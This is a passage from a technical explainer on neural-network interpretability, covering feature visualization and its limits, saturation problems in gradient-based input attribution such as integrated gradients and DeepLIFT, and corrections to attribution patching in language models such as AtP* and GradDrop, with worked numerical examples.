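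A larger backward slope fixes the third case. With a slope of 0.3, the calculated gradient for a dark pixel is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the pixel brightens. Its true score first falls to 0 and then rises to 0.98. A search that followed the true gradient instead of the surrogate would never accept that initial fall.

Linse and colleagues then tested ProxyGrad on ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They optimized images for its class scores from noise on a grey background, with every step the same length, and measured the results in the original ReLU network. The approximate average scores, with ProxyGrad at a well-chosen slope, were:

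| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

ProxyGrad's gains are moderate, and they don't measure how often it activates a hidden unit that starts switched off. Class scores don't pass through a ReLU, and the ordinary search already raised them a long way, so the benefit here must come from off units in earlier layers. Using leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes tended to do worse than the ordinary network, probably because it changes the function that the search is maximizing.

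### Checking the result

A surrogate gradient can point the search in the wrong direction. In ProxyGrad, the scores began to fall when the backward slope was too high. At a slope of 0.3, the search for the class "poncho" produced something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that a part of the network that processes faces had come to dominate the search. Such an image might well look meaningful to someone who didn't know the target class.

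The analyst therefore has to remove the override, run the final image through the unmodified network and record the target's activation. If the activation is zero, the image doesn't activate the unit, however clear it looks. A positive activation is worth comparing with the activation on the starting image and the highest activation on the dataset. The test image should have valid pixel values and none of the random shifts from the search.

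If the unit was dead on the dataset, a positive result also shows that it can fire. A result of zero is inconclusive, because the search may have stopped at a false peak and might have succeeded with a different start or slope.

### What the picture leaves out about inhibition

Even a successful search shows only half of what controls a unit. In most layers of a ReLU network, a unit's inputs are zero or positive, so its pre-activation is

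z = E − I + b,

where E is the total from inputs with positive weights (excitation), I is the size of the total from inputs with negative weights (inhibition), and b is the bias. Maximizing the activation pushes E up and I down. The picture shows what excites the unit and leaves out whatever would have kept it off.

A unit with b = −1 can be off for different reasons. One image gives E = 0 and I = 0, so z = −1, and nothing in the image excites the unit. Another gives E = 6 and I = 8, so z = −3, but without the inhibition the activation would have been 5. The activation and its gradient are zero for both images.

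Minimizing the activation does not reveal the inhibition on either image, because the activation is already zero. Minimizing z does produce a picture, but it reduces excitation as well as increasing inhibition. It might end at E = 0 and I = 20, where the unit would be off even without inhibition. The picture then shows things the unit has negative weights for, but not which of them ever affect its activation.

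Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that the ReLU's asymmetry makes standard visualization tools poorly suited to studying inhibition. They propose viewing *maximally tense images*, which both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit. They also split an image into the parts that excite the unit and the parts that inhibit it. In the example above, the second image is much tenser than the first. If a unit detects wolves, a tense image might be a husky on a lead, where the fur excites the unit and the lead suppresses it. A picture of an ideal wolf would not show that leads suppress the unit.

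### Do the pictures reflect normal processing?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit can dominate a visualization even if it is inactive on every training image. They demonstrated this with networks they had altered for the purpose, then asked whether visualizations are also misleading in unaltered networks.

Their test compares how a network processes visualizations and photographs. They used Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier that *Feature Visualization* also studies, and chose units in its last layer because each of these stands for a known class. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as a photo of a cat does. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units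 are strongest in both. They made three comparisons:

- two photos of the same class
- two photos of different classes
- a photo and a visualization of the same class

They rescaled the similarity scores so that photos of the same class averaged 1 and photos of different classes averaged 0. The test covered ten random classes with ten visualizations each, and left out photos that the network misclassified. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photos as a photo from another class was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

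A reviewer suggested that visualizations might fail because they are unlike the training data. To check, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photos, one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photos of the same class much more similarly than it processed photos and visualizations. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although visualizations may be much further from the training data than any set of photos.

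I and E aside, the measure has a weakness of its own, which is that it compares activations position by position.

The largest layer has 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. A visualization that repeats a cat's face across the image could score low even if it activates the same channels as a photo. The test also covers only class units in one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might give different results.

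### When a visualization is guaranteed to help

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what we can learn from any such picture. Suppose the search works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values, and someone uses these to predict the unit's activation on new images. Guessing the midpoint of the two values every time is never wrong by more than half the difference between them.

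The theorem shows that no prediction rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range. For any unit and any rule, some other function has the same highest and lowest points, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range on some input. This is true for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall.

Two functions of one input between 0 and 1 show why:

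f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a visualization can return the same two points for each. But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The same pair is used to prove a second theorem, that the two points can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

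The pictures fully determine a function if it is constant, or if it is a straight line in a single input, because two points fix the line. If we know that a function changes slowly enough, we can also use the pictures to tell whether its output for a new input is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Units in deep networks seldom meet these conditions.

These are worst-case results, so a visualization can still be informative about a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people picked which of two photos activated a unit more strongly. People did better than chance after seeing visualizations of the unit, and better still after seeing photos that strongly activated it. The theorem doesn't explain the advantage of photos, because it also applies to explanations based on the most activating photos. It does rule out trusting a picture without knowing anything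 else about the unit.

### The case for the method, and later work

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualization a useful tool. They advise using it to generate hypotheses, testing those hypotheses by other means, and always showing dataset examples as well. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. It argues for optimization mainly because optimization can separate what causes a unit to fire from what tends to appear alongside the cause. Dataset examples can't do this if, for example, every dog in the dataset is on grass.

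Some later methods try to make the pictures more like real images. *VITAL* (2025) aligns a visualization's internal features with those of real images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a search guided by a model of natural images, and argues that earlier methods lost information by going through text prompts. These methods may bring visualizations closer to the network's normal processing. But as *Feature Visualization* pointed out, when a learned model of images shapes the picture, it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from that model.

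Other recent results confirm that optimized images can be far from typical ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-selective region, their images produced a predicted response about four times that of a natural face photo. Bladon and Bent describe such images as super-stimuli rather than standard examples of a face.

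A high activation doesn't guarantee a clear picture, either. One channel that Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualized reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but its pictures were a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Activation and clarity seem more closely linked in text. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate prompts for 60 latents, and for the plain gradient-guided search, activation correlated with clarity at 0.645. Prompts that produced a higher activation than the best dataset example were nearly always understandable.

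### Which units end up in the gallery

Researchers often present visualizations as a gallery, but a unit gets a clear picture in it only if it is on for the starting image or responds to one of the remedies. Being in an early layer also helps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear pictures from early layers with a very basic search, but needed careful settings for later ones.

Units that respond to one thing also tend to be easier to visualize. In the same study, latents gave clearer pictures than raw channels, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Geirhos and colleagues found, in data on 84 units, that people tended to understand a unit's visualizations better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36). They treat this finding as preliminary because a second measure of how straight the search path was showed no relationship.

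The units most likely to be missing from the gallery are those that need strong, specific evidence before they fire and those that inhibition usually keeps off. Suppose that 600 of a layer's 1,000 units are active on noise, and that 60% of these give a clear picture, compared with 5% of the other 400. The gallery then has 360 clear pictures from the first group and 20 from the second, so units that start off make up 40% of the layer but about 5% of the gallery. A reader would wrongly conclude that the layer consists mainly of units that respond readily to simple patterns, because many of its most selective units are missing.

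Leaving blank spaces for the failures would show readers that some visualizations are missing. It would be even more useful to report each unit's activation on the starting image, any remedy used, and the final activation in the unmodified network. Readers could then tell a unit that never switched on from one that fired strongly but gave a confusing picture.

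## Saturation in input attribution

People usually ask which inputs produced a prediction when the network is confident in it. For these predictions, the output is often saturated, so even the inputs that raised it get low gradient scores.

### Two inputs with no gradient

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a small network that computes

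f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1.

| Input | Pre-activation of the ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Removing either input changes nothing, because the other is enough on its own. A test that removes inputs one at a time therefore agrees with the gradient that neither matters, yet removing both takes f from 1 to 0. (Attention heads in language models can cover for each other in a similar way.)

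Other functions flatten out gradually. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which has a slope of about 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0.034 at that point, although moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, uses the gradients on the way up to the plateau as well as those on it. The analyst chooses a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. After a fraction α of the journey, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score for feature i is

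IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

with the gradient taken at each point of the path. In words, the score is the distance the feature travels times its average gradient along the way.

With (0, 0) as the reference in the two-input example, the path follows the points (α, α), where f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Since x₁ changes by 1, its score is 0.5, and x₂ gets the same score. In the smooth example, the average of 5exp(−5α) between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the feature's score equals the whole change in the output.

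In both cases the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Write g(α) for the output at fraction α of the path. All the features move at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores. The argument holds only if f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, so it still works with the corners of a ReLU but fails if the output jumps.

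### Replacing slopes with differences

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records how much each internal value differs between the two. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the unchanged weights together, as in the chain rule.

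We can run it on the two-input example by splitting the network into z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, h = ReLU(z) and f = 1 − h.

| Value | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's slope at z = −1 is 0, but the ratio of its change in output to its change in input is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights from x₁ to z and from h to f are both −1, so the multiplier for x₁ is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Since x₁ changed by 1, its score is 0.5. The score for x₂ is also 0.5.

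DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree here, but they don't always, because DeepLIFT's ratios depend on how the network arranges its calculation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the left version, but 2 and −1 for the right. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradients of the function itself.

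### A correct total with a questionable division

All of those scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. In the two-input example, a path could raise x₁ to 1 first and x₂ afterwards. The whole rise in f then happens while x₁ is increasing, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Raising x₂ first reverses the scores. The straight line is special only because no other path always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That isn't a reason to prefer it when the roles or values differ.

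For the function min(x₁, x₂), with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 3) as the input, integrated gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ zero, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line between these points. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, which is meant to correct for saturation, therefore produces a false negative here, as does DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input 0.5, and calls the choice between the answers somewhat subjective. The choice is less subjective if the question is whether the output depends on x₂ at all.

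Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule called RevealCancel for such cases. It tracks the positive and negative contributions to each unit separately and gives both inputs of the minimum equal credit. They tested it on a network that had to recognize when simulated DNA contained two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did.

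Path methods can also give credit to an input that makes no difference. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

If each input can only be 0 or 1, f always equals x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 there, so integrated gradients assigns x₂ a quarter of the credit.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, found this error in networks that detect particular groups of atoms in molecules. They set the weights of 14 such networks by hand, so they knew which atoms each one used. With an output stage that is flat at both 0 and 1, the plain gradient and gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients ranked the relevant atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. It failed on about 15% of molecules for one of the other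 three. In another, a carbon atom outside the target group outscored some of the atoms in it, even though scaling that carbon's features alone from zero to full strength never changed the prediction. The carbon affected the output only partway along the integration path, when the relevant atoms were also at partial strength. Matuszek and colleagues stress that one can't infer from their networks how common such errors are in trained ones.

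### The choice of reference

A feature that has the same value in the input and the reference gets a score of zero, whatever its gradient. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognizes the object by its dark outline. If the reference is already on the plateau, a feature that differs from it can also get a score of zero. In the two-input example, the output is 1 all the way from a reference of (1, 0) to the input (1, 1), so both scores are again zero.

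*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference input that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. An adversarial image can also give an output near zero, but it may still contain a recognizable object whose features could distort the scores. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the average frequency of each letter as the reference, and also using several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averaging the scores.

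Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero reference and an average reference gave opposite signs to most features of the same input. They argue that this is not in itself an error, since each reference corresponds to a different question. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference (1, 0) gives 0 and 1. The zero for x₁ is correct because x₁ is the same at (1, 0) and (1, 1), but it doesn't mean that x₁ has no effect on f.

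### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated gradients is meant to capture the gradients from the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested whether it does in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). For 2,500 ImageNet photos and three image classifiers, they found the point on the path where the output had completed 90% of its rise. They computed separate scores for the stretch before that point and the flat stretch after it.

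| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the 90% point | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Size of the flat stretch's scores, relative to the rising stretch's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Faithfulness, rising stretch only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness, flat stretch only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

In Inception-v3, the last 10% of the rise produced scores two and a half times as large as the first 90%. Completeness allows this because large positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum. The gradients in the flat stretch were smaller, but they accumulated over more of the path. The resulting scores also looked noisier.

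The faithfulness measure is the area between two output curves, one produced by blanking out pixels from the highest score down and the other from the lowest score up. A larger area means a better ranking. Miglani and colleagues improved this measure by 10% to 17% by dropping the flat stretch, a variant they call Split IG.

But inputs can still matter where the output is flat, because their effects may cancel. Take f = min(1, 4x₃) + 2x₁ − 2x₂, with all inputs moving from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of 2, −2 and 1, which match the effect of removing each one. Along the path the effects of x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the output reaches 90% of its rise at α = 0.225. Stopping there changes the scores to 0.45, −0.45 and 0.9, which wrongly makes x₃ look the most important. Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing Split IG with the ordinary scores and plotting the output along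 the path, which seems safer than always discarding the flat part.

Later variants handle the flat stretch differently. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes quickly. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided IG changes the path to keep gradients small, so irrelevant pixels with high gradients receive less attribution.

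Another decision is whether to explain the logit or the probability. If a sigmoid output has the logit x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), the probability can rise by at most 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the inputs (50, 0) and (100, 100). Going from the first to the second doubles what x₁ adds to the logit but halves x₁'s score from 0.5 to 0.25, because x₁ and x₂ now split the same 0.5. For this reason, they recommend explaining the logit. However, explaining the probability p multiplies the target logit's gradient by p(1 − p), which can reduce the noise from a flat stretch when p is close to 1.

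### Too few steps and noisy gradients

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. For 1 − exp(−5x), the true score is 0.993. Taking the gradient at the end of each equal step gives 0.766 with 10 steps, 0.944 with 50 and 0.969 with 100. Most of the error comes from missing the steep part near the start. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step gives 0.983 with 10 steps.

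*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in output. That check can miss errors that cancel. For f = exp(−5x₂) − exp(−5x₁), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the output at 0. The true scores are 0.993 and −0.993, but a single step gives 0.034 and −0.034, which also add up to 0. Increasing the number of steps until the individual scores stop changing helps avoid such errors.

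More steps don't help if the gradient is erratic. In deep networks, gradients can vary from one point to the next almost like random noise, and averaging along one line removes only some of this variation. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. That amounts to taking the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so the scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

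In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) reduce the noise while keeping the total. At each step they divide the change in output among the pixels using positive weights that add up to 1, so the total is correct whatever the weights are. Pixels with larger squared gradients get more weight, and a temperature setting controls how much more. At a very high temperature, every pixel would get an equal share. The scores would then be complete, stable and free of noise, but useless because they would not distinguish one pixel from another.

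Myana and colleagues chose a moderate temperature and compared their method with five others on six ImageNet classifiers. When they slightly disturbed the input, the largest change in their scores was about 30 to 200 times smaller than for the next-best method. Part of that gap may arise because spreading credit more evenly makes the individual scores small. On a measure that adjusts for score size, their method led by a factor of 1.4 to 13. On tests of whether the scores identify the pixels that the network uses, it led by only 0.44% on average. The method's main benefit is therefore that its scores are steadier, which alone is weak evidence that they are right.

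### A test with saturation set by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built networks in which the amount of saturation and the correct attribution were known. Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand so that they solved simple tasks perfectly. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. One task was to detect whether a string of the letters a to d contained a followed later by b, b by c, c by d, or d by c. In "aacb", for instance, the relevant letters are the two a's and the b.

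One network solved this task with counters that each increased by tanh(u) when the relevant letter appeared. A larger u pushes the tanh further into its flat region but hardly changes the counts. At u = 8, gradient times input gave every letter of the string "accb" a score of zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, because its path starts at zero, where the tanh is steep. Its scores looked noticeably different at u = 8, 16 and 64, even though the counter steps differed by less than 0.001.

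A second network solved the same task by simulating an automaton, which updates its current state after every letter. Hao took 100 random strings that each contained at least one of the letter pairs. He kept removing the highest-scoring letter from each string, recalculating the scores each time, until no pair was left. The better the scores, the fewer letters have to be removed.

| Method | Letters removed, counter network | Letters removed, automaton network |
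|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing one letter at a time (occlusion) | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients was close to ideal on the counter network and barely better than random on the automaton, although the two networks classify every string identically. Its path includes inputs that aren't strings, such as half of an "a", and the networks may disagree on those. Someone with a trained network wouldn't know which kind they had. The test is unusually clean because a string with a letter removed is still a valid input, whereas a photo with blanked-out pixels may be unlike anything in the training data.

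For another of Hao's networks, which had to predict the next closing bracket, all the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave scores of zero everywhere. Integrated gradients probably failed because it used too few steps. The network multiplies the signal from an opening bracket by 50 × 2ᵏ before applying tanh, where k is the number of open brackets it can store. For k = 4 the factor is 800, so the tanh finishes almost all of its rise in the first 0.4% of the path, and a coarse set of steps would miss it. The completeness check would catch this failure if the network's output differs between the input and the reference, because scores of zero can't add up to that difference.

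### How the methods compare now

Path methods help when saturation is severe, but ordinary networks may not be saturated enough for them to help much. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation failures were not common there. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also reports a small gap between integrated gradients and the plain gradient on images. In its pointing test, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, the plain gradient scored 0.556, integrated gradients 0.635 and SmoothGrad 0.789. In a second test, which removes the top-scoring pixels and tracks the output, integrated gradients and the plain gradient nearly tied at 6.27 and 6.33 (lower is better), while SmoothGrad scored 6.05. Noise seems to have been a bigger problem than saturation in these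 tests.

Myana and colleagues got the opposite result for SmoothGrad on their own pixel tests. On ResNet101, for example, restoring pixels in order of their scores gave 0.183 for SmoothGrad and 0.395 for integrated gradients, where higher is better. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the models, the settings and the details of the test. Such tests also have a known flaw, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes: the shape of the removed region can itself reveal information about the object. Checking scores against the object's outline avoids that problem but assumes the network relies on the object, not the background.

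A more direct check is to change a feature and see whether its score predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. It compared scores from integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature. When the scores came from a nonlinear network, their size correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.28 for both methods. Neither method's scores significantly predicted whether the output would go up or down.

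## Saturated attention and cancelling paths in language models

Attribution patching can miss an important part of a language model because the softmax in each attention head can saturate, just as a plain gradient can miss an important pixel when a classifier's output saturates. A part can also score near zero when the softmax isn't saturated, either because its effects along different paths nearly cancel or because the head can get the same information from another token.

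### How attention works

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them, so each final list is the total of all the layers' contributions.

To move information between tokens, an attention head computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token so far and adds up the products. This gives the attention scores a₁, a₂ and so on. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights s₁, s₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

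o = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Patching a value vector changes the attention output o in proportion to the change in the vector, so a gradient predicts the change in o exactly. Queries and keys affect o only through the softmax, which is nonlinear, so a gradient can badly mispredict the effect of patching them.

### When the softmax is flat

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores of 8 and 0. The first token's weight is σ(8) = 0.9997. If patching that token's key lowers its score by 10, to −2, its weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the weight at a score of 8 is 0.00034, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is −0.003.

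The gradient is much more accurate in the other direction, as with a ReLU that is off in only one of the two runs. At a score of −2 the slope is 0.105, so the predicted change from raising the score by 10 is 1.05, and the true change is 0.88.

(Flat softmaxes are a problem for training as well. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) warns that the gradients of sharply peaked attention can become small enough to slow or even stop learning.)

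Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in the language model Pythia-12B. They used a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and took the replacement activations from a matching prompt about Beijing. They compared each component's rank by attribution patching with its rank by actual patching. Many of the worst misses were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation were the cause.

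### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, the corrected version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues propose, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the calculation after it. If patching a query or key changes the weights from s to s′, the new estimate is

Σⱼ (s′ⱼ − sⱼ) × gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the measured output M with respect to weight j. In the example above, let M be 3 times the first token's weight. Plain attribution patching gives −0.01 for the key, while the corrected estimate is −0.88 × 3 = −2.64, which is exact because M is linear in the weight.

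For queries, the correction takes about as much computation as running the attention step once more, using the second prompt's queries and the first prompt's keys. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights for every later query. In a text of T tokens, repeating the softmax for every key and every query would take on the order of T³ operations.

There is a shortcut, because patching one key changes only one score per query. If that token's weight goes from p to p′, all the other weights are simply multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). The new weight is

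p′ = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + change in score).

This reduces the work to the order of T² operations, and the whole correction takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, the correction accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement on attention components.

However, the correction changes only the scores of the queries and keys themselves. A component in layer 3 might matter because it changes a query in layer 10, but its estimate still uses the gradient through layer 10's saturated softmax, so that estimate can stay near zero.

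Kramár and colleagues describe how to extend the correction to connections between components. The extended method estimates how much the layer 3 component changes the layer 10 query, then recomputes the softmax with the changed query. They propose the same approach for units in feed-forward layers, where the method would estimate the change in a unit's pre-activation and then apply the nonlinear function exactly. For a ReLU unit that is off at z = −2, this would show the effect of a change that brings z to 3.

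### How far a small weight has to move

The softmax is also flat where a weight is close to 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* calculates that if a token has a small weight α and the other scores stay fixed, its score must rise by about log(1/α) for the weight to reach one half.

For α = 0.001, log(1/α) is 6.9. Raising the score by 3 brings the weight only to 0.02, but raising it by 10 brings it to 0.96, while a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of 0.01. The required rise grows slowly as the weight shrinks (it is only 13.8 for a weight of one in a million), so a tiny weight is poor evidence that a token couldn't become important.

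The paper also gives an idea of how much this matters in real models by studying distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's internal state so that patching along it moves the answer towards the other prompt's. For 18,221 combinations of layer and text region in six small models, the paper used gradients to estimate the largest effect that patching along any single direction could have. The trained direction's effect exceeded this estimate in 4,894 cases. Keeping the later attention weights at their original values removed 85% of the effect in those cases, so most of it came from changes in attention.

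Ordinary patching, which replaces the whole state, depended much less on attention weights. Across all 18,221 combinations, it kept 90% of its total effect when the later attention weights were held fixed. Saturated attention may therefore explain only a small part of what ordinary patching finds on such tasks, even though it can completely hide a particular query or key.

### Effects that cancel

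Each layer adds to a running total, so a component can affect the output in two ways. Its contribution stays in the total to the end, which is its direct effect. That contribution is also part of the input to later layers and changes what they add, which is its indirect effect.

Suppose the direct effect of a patch is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, so the total is 0.5. If the gradient estimate is accurate for the direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated total is 3 − 3 = 0.

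AtP\*'s remedy for this, called GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers. Each pass blocks the gradient through one layer's output. The component's score is

(1/(L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer blocked|,

where the sum covers all L layers. The formula divides by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the component is in layer 1 of a five-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 leaves only the direct effect, which is 3. Blocking layer 2, 4 or 5 leaves both effects, which cancel to 0. The score is therefore 3/4 = 0.75, whereas plain attribution patching gives 0.

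In a model with 36 layers, the same component would score only 3/35, or about 0.09, well below its true effect. That is tolerable if the method is used to choose which components to actually patch, because a score of 0.09 may still put the component on the shortlist. But GradDrop can also fail completely. If the gradient estimates that two heads in layer 3 have effects of +3 and −3, the score stays at zero because every backward pass either includes both heads or blocks both.

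### GradDrop in practice

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the feed-forward units of Pythia-12B, again with the Barcelona prompt. It greatly improved the ranks of the most important units that plain attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, they divided the size of each unit's direct effect by that of its total effect. The three most significant misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 over all units and 0.77 over those with any direct effect.

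A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect cancelled most of the direct one. If the total is 1 and the direct effect is 12.2, the indirect effect is −11.2, and overestimating its size by 9% would bring the estimated total to zero. The unit with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect routes. Three units on one prompt pair are enough to show that the problem occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

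GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts. Whether two effects nearly cancel tends to depend on the exact prompt, so a component that plain attribution patching misses on one prompt may score well on the next. For a single pair of prompts, they therefore recommend the full AtP\*. For a large set of prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for feed-forward units. (They also provide a statistical bound on the size of the effects that AtP\* may still have missed.)

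Averaging doesn't remove every error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error often recurs across prompts for the same task. They measured the exact effects of patching some attention heads on a set of prompts, then used the average errors in the estimates to correct the estimates for new prompts. On prompts that asked for facts, this reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. But on a task about names, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models.

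### When another token takes over

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe "attention self-repair", a kind of cancellation inside a single softmax.

Write gₖ for the gradient of M with respect to weight sₖ, as before. Raising the score aⱼ raises sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ. The chain rule gives

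dM/daⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ sⱼsₖgₖ,

where the sum covers every token except j. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

dM/daⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

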